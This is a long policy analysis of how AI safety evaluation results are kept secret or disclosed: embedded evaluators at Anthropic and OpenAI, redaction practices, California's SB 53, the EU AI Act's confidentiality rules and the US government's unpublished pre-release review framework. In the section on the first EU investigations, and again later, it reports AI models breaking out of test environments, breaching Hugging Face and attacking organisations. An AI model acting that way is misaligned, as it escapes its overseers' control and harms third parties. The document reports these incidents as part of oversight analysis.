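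In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies (Amodei, 2026). He committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long document is not necessarily complete.

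Amodei also wanted evaluators to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They said the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to rivals.

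Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, according to Reuters' sources, but one source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports the companies' replies. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that those it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and sign off new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

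The replies confirm part of the report, but two anonymous sources are not much evidence about private negotiations, and people on one side of a negotiation may describe the other side's position harshly. A right to approve a new firm's reports is a form of editorial control, even if temporary. New firms also most need protection, because they have no reputation to lose by giving in to a company and may want another contract. Anthropic recognises a version of this problem in its own criteria, under which evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

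Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. METR published its assessment of research at Anthropic on 5 November, with most of its best evidence redacted. On a strict reading, Anthropic kept Amodei's promise, which covered "key findings" but not the evidence for them. Anyone who took "without editorial control" to mean that evaluators would decide what went into their reports had expected more than Anthropic delivered.

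The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an embedded evaluator may see source code, training data and plans, and METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company staff observe evaluators at work, and stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would do fairly little harm if it applied only to individuals, but much more if it applied to whole organisations, because few of them can do this work and one that has seen several companies can compare them. Observation may make an employee who knows of a failing safeguard less willing to mention it, because a colleague would be listening.

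Both companies were also preparing for stock market flotations that could be very large, which made their secrets more valuable and bad news more damaging. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this can lead to arguments and redactions.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November were more specific than either company's promises. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. The terms allow it to explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but argued that the programme fell short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as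 employees. Some former OpenAI safety researchers called the conditions unacceptable, according to the same post.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

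Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot settle who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company may have good grounds to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential information, even by sharing it with a trusted evaluator. But cautious employees elsewhere in the industry might now tell evaluators as little as possible. The contract with the evaluator could reduce this risk by naming the subjects staff may discuss and the channel they should use, and by barring the company from punishing anyone who keeps to those terms. Clear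 terms would also protect the company, because an employee who went beyond them could not claim to have misunderstood them.

### Making cuts less misleading

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but lets them redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

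SB 53 does not let a developer redact a result because it is embarrassing. The duty to keep the original gives this rule some force, because the state's attorney general could later read a bad result that the developer had redacted as a trade secret. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A document that misleads because of its redactions might break this rule, although the exception would probably make such a case hard to win.

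SB 53 has two weaknesses as a protection for evaluators. First, the developer decides what to redact, and nobody has to approve the redactions before publication. Second, the law covers the developer's own documents and gives outside evaluators no right to publish what they found, though the developer must disclose the extent to which they took part in its assessments.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 distinguished more sharply between what the public and the state could see. Developers would publish a redacted safety protocol, and the attorney general could request a copy redacted only where federal law required it. The governor then obtained amendments that brought the act much closer to California's. Giving the fuller copy to an official who can check whether the developer has described its redactions honestly is still a good idea for any future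 law on evaluations.

Evaluators can do something similar without a law by stating whether redactions affect their conclusions. METR has the right to tell readers whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted information. It made similar statements in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's statements have varied a lot by subject.

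| METR publication | What METR told readers about the cuts |
|---|---|
| Study of agents at four companies | Nothing important to its conclusions was redacted, except where noted |
| November review of Anthropic's section on automated research | The review describes every cut that was important to its conclusions |
| November assessment of research at Anthropic | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

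Readers can treat the published evidence in the study of four companies as more or less complete, but with the assessment of Anthropic's research they have to decide how far to trust METR. Stating whether evidence was withheld takes a sentence or two and rarely gives away a secret, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. The statement is more useful if it also says whether the missing evidence was reassuring or worrying, as METR's October review did about monitoring.

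The evaluator can prepare for redactions by stating precisely what it is testing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. One claim Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If OpenAI cut all the evidence from the report, readers would still learn whether Apollo accepted the claim. If the question were broader, such as whether the company manages its risks well, a few cuts could leave readers with almost no information.

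None of these measures settles a disagreement about whether a particular redaction is justified. A neutral arbiter could settle it by reading the passage with and without the redaction and hearing both sides. The arbiter would ask what a competitor could do with the information, whether replacing it with a range or a paraphrase would protect it, and whether omitting it would mislead readers. The terms that METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo have described do not include such an arbiter.

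The closest precedents come from European law. Gauci's *Secrecy Without Oversight* cites a 2025 credit scoring case in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a court or supervisory authority, not the company, decides whether information is protected. European competition cases also use "confidentiality rings", which allow only a small group of people to read sensitive documents. Gauci proposes that expert panels examine AI systems in confidence and that companies have 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy. If they failed, the regulator would automatically get access to the material in a secure setting.

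Gauci's proposals concern what regulators may see. Publication needs a more lenient deadline rule, because a published secret cannot be made secret again. If a developer misses the deadline for justifying a redaction, the evaluator could publish its report without the disputed passage and state that the developer gave no adequate reason for the cut. The arbiter of such disputes would need technical knowledge and would be one more person who might leak the secret. The arbiter would also have to work quickly, since the developer could release a better model before a three-month dispute ended.

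Developers have little reason to accept an arbiter voluntarily while they can choose who evaluates them. Some experts told Reuters that, without agreed standards and legislation, companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. Amodei has since asked for legislation himself, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators, alongside testing and auditing, among five elements that a federal or other AI safety law should contain. Such a law would need to specify who makes the final decision on an evaluator's report. If it left that to the contract, developers would have to let evaluators in but could still negotiate over what the evaluators could publish.

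## The confidentiality rules of the EU AI Office

EU law already gives the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, the power to rule on some disputes about secrecy. The Commission's rules deal mostly with what the regulator and an accused company may see, and much less with what the public may see. The AI Act mandates the evaluations, but most of the detail about reporting them comes from the voluntary code of practice. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how the rules work in practice.

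In a hypothetical example of how these rules fit together, a developer tests a new hosted model before launch and finds that an attack gets past its biological safeguards in 40 of 100 attempts. The developer adds a filter, and the attack then works in 5 of 100.

### What the developer hands over

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to run and document tests like this, but does not require it to send anyone the results. The developer must report only serious incidents, and an attack that succeeds in a laboratory and harms nobody would not normally count as one. The AI Office can still request the documentation, but it has to know what to ask for.

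The code of practice fills this gap for developers that sign it. In the final text, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), signatories commit to writing a "Safety and Security Model Report" before they place a model on the market, notifying the Office of it and keeping it up to date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report covers the risks the developer identified, how it reduced them, how the model behaves and what outside evaluators found. The Office should therefore learn about both the 40 and the 5.

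The EU AI Office may not learn the evaluation results early enough to matter. The code of practice commits developers to creating the report before release, but the Office normally receives it by the time the model goes on the EU market, which could mean the same day. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) instead says developers must submit the report before release. A developer that launches in the United States first can deliver it even later. The delay matters most for an open-weight model, because thousands of people might download the weights before the Office begins reading. The Act excuses many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk.

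The Office does get some information earlier. Developers must notify the Commission when a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. Under the safety chapter published by the European Commission, signatories must also settle their general safety framework at least two weeks before the release. The framework includes the developer's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. This forecast of adverse findings may be more useful for planning than a finished report that arrives on launch day.

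Companies that build products on the model have a weaker claim. Signatories promise them documentation about the model. If these companies need more information to understand the model's capabilities and limits, they can request it, and signatories promise to provide it, normally within 14 days. A company that makes laboratory software, for example, could reasonably ask how well the biological safeguards work. But the developer may withhold trade secrets, and the commitment does not mention test scores.

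### When the Office runs its own test

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Office to evaluate models itself but does not require it to, so a developer could release many models without the Office testing any of them. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then evaluate a model if the information it has requested from the developer is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or if it is investigating systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Before asking for access to the model, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the developer's own tests and safeguards.

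If the Office decides to test a model, it can demand much more than evaluators usually obtain by contract. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, allows the Commission to request the model's weights, its source code and the systems that host it, up to everything the developer's own employees can access.

The AI Office can also require the developer to turn off any logging that would record what the testers do, so that the developer doesn't see the test questions and can't train its next model on them. The EU's confidentiality rules therefore protect the regulator's tests as well as the company's secrets.

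### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

Article 78 (reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*) covers everything that a developer submits under Article 55. It imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, but it does not stop a developer from publishing its own results.

The first paragraph requires these bodies to protect five interests "in particular" when handling the information they obtain, so the list is not exhaustive.

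| Protected interest | What it might cover in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code | The design of the new filter |
| Effective application of the Act, including investigations and audits | The Office's private test questions |
| Public and national security | The wording of the attack |
| Criminal or administrative proceedings | Evidence for a possible fine |
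| Classified information | Comments from an intelligence agency |

Neither score fits clearly into any of these rows. "40 of 100" gives a competitor nothing to copy, and after the repair it gives an attacker very little. A cautious official could still withhold both scores because an investigation might follow, or because they count as "confidential business information", a phrase in the first row. Margoni and King (2026) warn in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that developers may stretch that phrase to cover whatever they prefer to hide. They argue that it should mean only trade secrets in the usual sense.

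Under the second paragraph, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it for that purpose. Deletion reduces the damage from a theft, but it also makes later research harder. Researchers could compare the FDA's rejection letters with company press releases only because the agency had kept letters going back to 2008. If the Office deletes old model reports, nobody will be able to compare them with what AI developers told the public.

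The third paragraph covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with one another or with the Commission. It requires consultation before disclosure in certain sensitive cases where police, border or asylum authorities use high-risk AI systems, so it will seldom affect a test of a general-purpose model.

The fourth paragraph of Article 78 matters most for adverse findings. Under it, the earlier paragraphs do not affect the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, so an official need not treat the article as a bar to warning hospitals about a failing safeguard. But the paragraph only preserves rights and duties that exist elsewhere. It creates no new duty to warn, so the Office still has to decide when a warning is justified.

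The fifth paragraph allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU, where necessary, if a confidentiality arrangement guarantees adequate protection. This probably does not cover UK AISI and CAISI, the bodies that would have most use for the information, because they test models but do not regulate them. The Commission might therefore need another legal basis, or the developer's consent, to send them a model report. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter urged the Office to work much more closely with other jurisdictions while respecting trade secrets, but a narrow reading of "regulatory authorities" could hinder this.

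The European Commission's *Recital 167* justifies this caution by presenting confidentiality as a condition for trustful cooperation between authorities. The same reasoning applies to cooperation with developers.

### When a trade secret may come out anyway

The first row of the table has an exception. The duty to protect trade secrets does not apply in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016. That article tells courts to reject a company's claim against someone who acquired, used or disclosed a secret in one of four situations:

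- The person was exercising freedom of expression and information, which includes the freedom of the media.
- The person revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest.
- A worker told the workers' representatives, who needed the information to do their job.
- The person was protecting some other legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

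Suppose an engineer discovers that the developer told the Office the attack worked in 4 attempts instead of 40, and reveals this to protect the public. The second exception should cover the engineer. It would probably not cover a colleague who posts the filter's design online, because the design is not needed to show the wrongdoing. The drafting experts thought existing protection for whistleblowers was too limited and recommended that the Office set up a dedicated channel for them, with clear rules about trade secrets.

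How the exceptions apply to the Office is less clear, because they were written as defences for people whom a company sues. Margoni and King read Article 78 as allowing authorities to disclose a trade secret to protect a legitimate interest. Even on that reading, the exceptions permit disclosure but do not require it, and they affect only the first of the five interests. If the secret also shows how to get past a biological safeguard, the Office can still withhold it on security grounds.

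### Experts, lawyers and the one-week objection

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. Under Article 3 of the implementing regulation, it must check whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months and take any such contract into account. These contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. If they did, METR and Apollo Research would both be ruled out, because both have such agreements.

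The experts must keep what they learn confidential, maintain proper information security and follow the EU treaties' rule on professional secrecy, which still binds people after their job ends. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect a secret. The regulation does not entitle experts to publish findings or to tell readers that something is missing. Apollo kept both rights, within limits, in its contract with OpenAI. An evaluator may therefore be able to say less after working for the Commission than after working under a contract like Apollo's, even though it may have seen more.

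The rules on disputed secrets apply once the Commission opens formal proceedings that could end in a fine. The Commission sends the company preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply. Under Article 8, the company may then ask to see the file. It receives every document cited in the findings, with other people's secrets redacted. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the rest of the file without redactions, but they may not show it to their client. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, both that person and the company must inform the Commission. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from this group, and it does not give access to its own internal papers.

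This is the kind of confidentiality ring that Gauci wanted to borrow from competition law, and it could work well for AI tests. If the Commission's case rests on private questions about virology, the developer's outside experts can check whether the questions were fair without revealing them to the engineers who train the next model. But the ring exists for the developer's defence, so it excludes customers, researchers and journalists. A company that built a product on the model and complained about it gets only a chance to give its views before the Commission closes the case.

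Article 9 sets out how to contest a claim of secrecy. By default, the Commission does not disclose business secrets, but it can set a deadline by which the company must give reasons for each passage it wants to protect, supply a version with those passages clearly removed, and briefly describe what each one contains. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

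The Commission may decide to disclose a passage because it is not a secret, or because there is an "overriding interest" in disclosure even though it is. The Commission must then tell the company, which has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can adopt a decision that gives reasons and sets a disclosure date at least one week after it notifies the company of the decision. That week gives the company time to ask an EU court to suspend the decision.

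In the invented case, the developer might claim that the figure of 40 in 100 is a business secret. It would have to explain why, and embarrassment would not be a sufficient reason. A claim covering the description of the filter might have a better chance, and the Commission could accept that claim and still disclose the figure. These rules are much stricter with companies than the contracts between developers and evaluators are. However, the Commission is not a neutral arbiter, because it both brings the case and decides which of the defendant's secrets may be disclosed.

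The procedure covers only information that the Commission obtains for formal proceedings. If the Office reads a model report and files it, the one-week period never starts, because nobody has proposed to disclose anything. None of the regulation's 15 articles requires the Commission to publish the result of an evaluation, and neither does Article 92 of the AI Act.

The Commission could probably publish a result anyway. Article 78 protects information that the authorities obtain, but a sentence such as "the safeguards failed our test in June and passed in July" reveals no source code, attack or test question. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission ask companies to mark the secret parts of its decisions, which suggests that the Commission expects others to read some of those decisions. Publication is therefore a choice, much as it was for the FDA. An urgent case might force some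 disclosure. If there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, which customers would notice even without an explanation.

### Summaries "as necessary"

The public can learn test results mainly through the code's tenth commitment, under which signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports "as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. The developer makes the first judgement about what is necessary. If a developer publishes nothing, its model may be harmless or it may be interpreting "necessary" narrowly and, as in Dye's model of voluntary disclosure, an outsider cannot tell which.

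Signatories' publications are only indirect evidence of how they apply the rule. The system cards for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 contain more than most people would expect from a "summary". But both companies were publishing system cards before the code existed, so they might have published these without it. Outsiders also cannot check what the companies left out by comparing the cards with the confidential model reports, the way METR could compare the two versions of Anthropic's risk report.

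The AI Office holds the model reports, so it can compare them with their summaries. Without revealing anything confidential, it could state that it has read both versions and that the summary is not misleading. The code does not commit it to doing so.

The code's transparency chapter is weaker still. It "encourages" signatories to consider whether they can publish any of the documentation they keep for regulators and customers. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* argues that the last round of drafting concentrated on model providers, which may have weakened the standard, and warns of a false sense of security. The criticism of the drafting process is hard to assess from the final text, but the warning seems fair for summaries, because readers may assume that an official code guarantees more than the words "as necessary" do.

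### Asking the Commission for the documents

Regulation 1049/2001 also gives EU citizens, and anyone who lives or has a registered office in the EU, a right of access to documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer a request. Someone who is refused can ask it to reconsider, and after a second refusal can complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court.

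The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine public security, however strong the public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If these exceptions cover only part of a document, the requester should get the rest.

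Suppose a journalist in Milan asks for the invented developer's model report. The AI Office would withhold the attack transcripts for security reasons and the filter's design for commercial reasons. The two scores should be easier to obtain, particularly a few months after the repair. But the journalist has to know the report exists before asking for it, and the reply may take months to arrive and have nine out of ten pages blacked out.

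Two older lines of cases support different approaches to confidentiality. In *EnBW*, from 2014, the EU's Court of Justice allowed the Commission to presume that the documents in a cartel file were confidential, without examining them one by one. In *PTC Therapeutics*, from 2020, the Court upheld a decision by the European Medicines Agency to release most of a company's clinical study report on a drug the agency had authorised. The company had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm it.

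A model report looks more like the clinical study, since both contain a company's evidence that its product is safe enough to sell. The comparison with cartels becomes stronger if the Commission opens proceedings, because the report is then part of an investigation. The public could therefore lose access to a report just when the regulator began to suspect that something was wrong with the model.

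### The first investigations

The Commission may soon have to apply these rules to a real case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the requests as the first test of the Act's enforcement.

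*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. Its spokesperson confirmed less, saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. A fine could reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

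Both incidents happened during tests, which makes it harder to apply the Act to them. Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered these incidents. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives that view some support because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its use.

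The answer affects more than these two companies. If the exemption is broad, the Office may be unable to use its power to evaluate a model until the model is on sale, and could learn about dangerous behaviour in the laboratory only if the developer chose to describe it. Evaluation after release would be too late for an open-weight model. The power to keep a model off the market through interim measures suggests that the Commission expects to act earlier in at least some cases, but a procedural regulation cannot widen the scope of the Act.

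The investigations would also be the first use of the confidentiality rules. Until proceedings open, Article 78 covers the companies' replies and the detailed procedure of Article 9 does not apply. Once they open, the Commission could demand reasons for every passage the companies want to keep secret. The public knows about these incidents because OpenAI and Anthropic announced them. If the Commission finds out more, for example that a European company was among the victims, it will have to decide whether to tell anyone outside the case.

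### Is it enough for an authority to decide?

Margoni and King defend a system in which companies may keep secrets, but an authority decides what counts as one. The company has to prove its claim, the authority has to give reasons that a court can review, and the public still gets an intelligible account of whatever remains secret. They base this on the 2025 credit scoring case that Gauci also relies on, and on *Antea Polska*, a 2022 case about public contracts. In *Antea Polska*, the Court of Justice held that an authority may not simply accept a bidder's assertion that something is a trade secret. Even when the assertion is true, the authority must disclose the essential content in neutral form as far as it can.

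This would work well in the invented case. The Office would agree that the filter's design is secret, reject the claim that the scores are too, and publish a sentence stating that a new filter had cut successful attacks from 40 in 100 to 5 in 100. Margoni and King also propose a public register of anonymised rulings on secrecy, so that companies learn which claims fail and stop making them.

Margoni and King, however, wrote about the summary of training content that the Act requires developers to publish, and asked how much of it trade secrecy may remove. The Act does not require anyone to publish evaluation results, so an authority that rejects a developer's claim to secrecy does not thereby give anybody a right to read them. Their case for a presumption of openness also depends on what people can do with the information. A novelist, for example, needs to know about training data to enforce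 a copyright. Publishing a score on biological safeguards protects everybody a little but gives no particular person a legal claim to bring, which makes it harder to fit into their argument, although the public has at least as much at stake.

Gauci's criticism is also mostly about regulators' access to information rather than the public's. He argues that companies can use secrecy to obstruct regulators, and that the Act has no procedure for settling such disputes. He quotes Article 78 as providing that confidentiality must not hinder effective enforcement, but the article contains no such provision, so its text is even weaker on this point than he suggests. The implementing regulation has since addressed part of his complaint through broad powers of access and deadlines. Gauci accepts that publication can expose companies to reverse engineering and competitive harm, and his proposals would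 mainly give authorities more information in secure settings.

A reader who wants to know whether a model is safe could therefore learn nothing new even if both reforms succeed. There is a reasonable case for this, since the Office can read transcripts that nobody should publish, and one competent regulator with all the evidence may judge a model better than the public could from a summary. But that case depends on the Office being competent, adequately staffed and willing to act, which outsiders cannot check if its findings are unpublished. The experts who drafted the safety chapter wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and Margoni and King themselves warn that a lack of staff could become the bottleneck.

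A public list of the evaluations the Office has carried out under Article 92, with the subject of each and a one-line verdict, would answer much of the objection. The list would reveal no method and probably no trade secret, and the developer could have a week to object, as it does in formal proceedings. The Commission appears to have the power to publish such a list now.

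## Reviews whose results stay inside government: the United States and China

The White House has not published the rules for its review of unreleased models, in which developers take part voluntarily, whereas the EU has published the rules under which it may keep test results confidential. China requires an assessment by law and publishes a list of the services that completed it, but not the assessment results.

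### What the order of 2 June set up

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed that threshold. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, advises on the design of this process, but the order does not list NIST among those the director consults when deciding.

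The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for access. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order does not set how long these partners have the model before its public release.

The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden found no penalties in the order, but thought that developers who don't take part might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

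The government can also take harsher measures. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Five senators wrote in a letter that the department had cited an undisclosed security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The government restored some trusted partners' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June.

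An adverse finding therefore kept most customers from using two products for 18 days, and outsiders still cannot judge whether it justified the suspension. The senators asked how the administration distinguishes between an isolated jailbreak, a fixable weakness, and a capability that makes a model too dangerous. They also asked how a company could submit technical evidence or appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

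### Rules, thresholds and results

The US arrangement involves three kinds of secrecy, and the case for each is different. The examples in this table are invented.

| What is secret | Example | Who may learn it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | Developers submit a finished model, and a panel from four agencies reviews it | Selected companies |
| The thresholds | A model is covered if it completes 20 of 32 steps in a simulated attack | Officials with clearance, and others they choose to tell |
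| The results for each model | This model completed 24 steps | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |

Secrecy is hardest to justify for the rules, because an attacker gains little from knowing which officials review a model or how a company can appeal. Some passages, such as those on how the government stores a model's weights, might help a thief, but the government could redact them.

A better argument for secret thresholds is that a developer that knew the limit was 20 steps could train its model to stop at 19. Publishing the threshold could also show hostile governments which abilities worry the NSA. But secrecy makes it hard for developers to predict whether their models will need a review, and customers cannot tell what falling below the threshold means.

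The security case for withholding results depends on how detailed they are. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers, but it does not provide for telling the public, even after a developer has fixed any problems found.

Some of the rules have leaked. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies carry out the review. During the 30 days, the model must be kept in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff might be unable to use their model freely during the review (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private.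 Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026).

The framework also excludes open models, and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once released. Review before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall them. A voluntary American scheme would probably not have attracted Chinese developers, but American developers of open-weight models might have wanted a review. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

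### How the dispute developed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished. The next day, officials went through it with a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it and that uninvited companies still did not know what it contained.

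Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, the criteria for choosing them and the legal authority for the review, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Its *Complaint* (2026) names as defendants the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls.

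On 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the president in a letter to publish the framework. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it. Gold (*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026) notes that the signatories ranged from conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen.

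Within days the government released 132 pages to Protect Democracy. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they were almost entirely redacted. Marcus could learn little from them except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the correspondence.

In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of document. On 30 October the government refused to release any of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal to produce key documents despite a September agreement. No court appears to have ruled on the government's reasons by early December.

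### Corruption, mistakes and small developers

Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that secrecy of this kind is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". For example, an official could favor a friend or a political donor when choosing trusted partners. A bank chosen this way could get a powerful hacking model a month before its competitors and use it to find and repair its own weaknesses first. The competitors would not know that they had been passed over. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the administration's record of rewarding and punishing companies makes this a realistic worry.

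There is no public evidence that officials have chosen partners corruptly, and they may have chosen well. The critics object that nobody outside the government can check. The government could answer much of this objection by publishing its selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry, without naming any of them.

Secrecy can also allow mistakes to go unnoticed. Protect Democracy compares the government's silence with the response to the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. Outside experts could look for errors in both accounts about six weeks after the incident. But they cannot tell whether the federal review tests for this kind of behaviour, so they do not know whether there is a gap to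 point out. Similarly, other researchers might have disagreed about the seriousness of the jailbreak that led to the June suspension.

The third complaint is about sharing the framework only with the largest companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories warn that this could entrench those companies' models and encourage regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. It could also defeat part of the framework's purpose, because small companies may stay out of a review they know nothing about, as Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports.

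Nolan reports that exclusion from the review could help open-weight developers that are trying to catch up with the leaders, because they face fewer regulatory obstacles. But customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", even though the government has published no verdict on them. Publishing the framework would at least let customers see how much a review involves.

### The government's reasons and the law

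The White House has offered few reasons in public. In August an official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios reported the remark, and Protect Democracy quotes it in its complaint. The letter of 30 October gives a more specific reason, that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages and said it could not separate out any part for release.

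| Record | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
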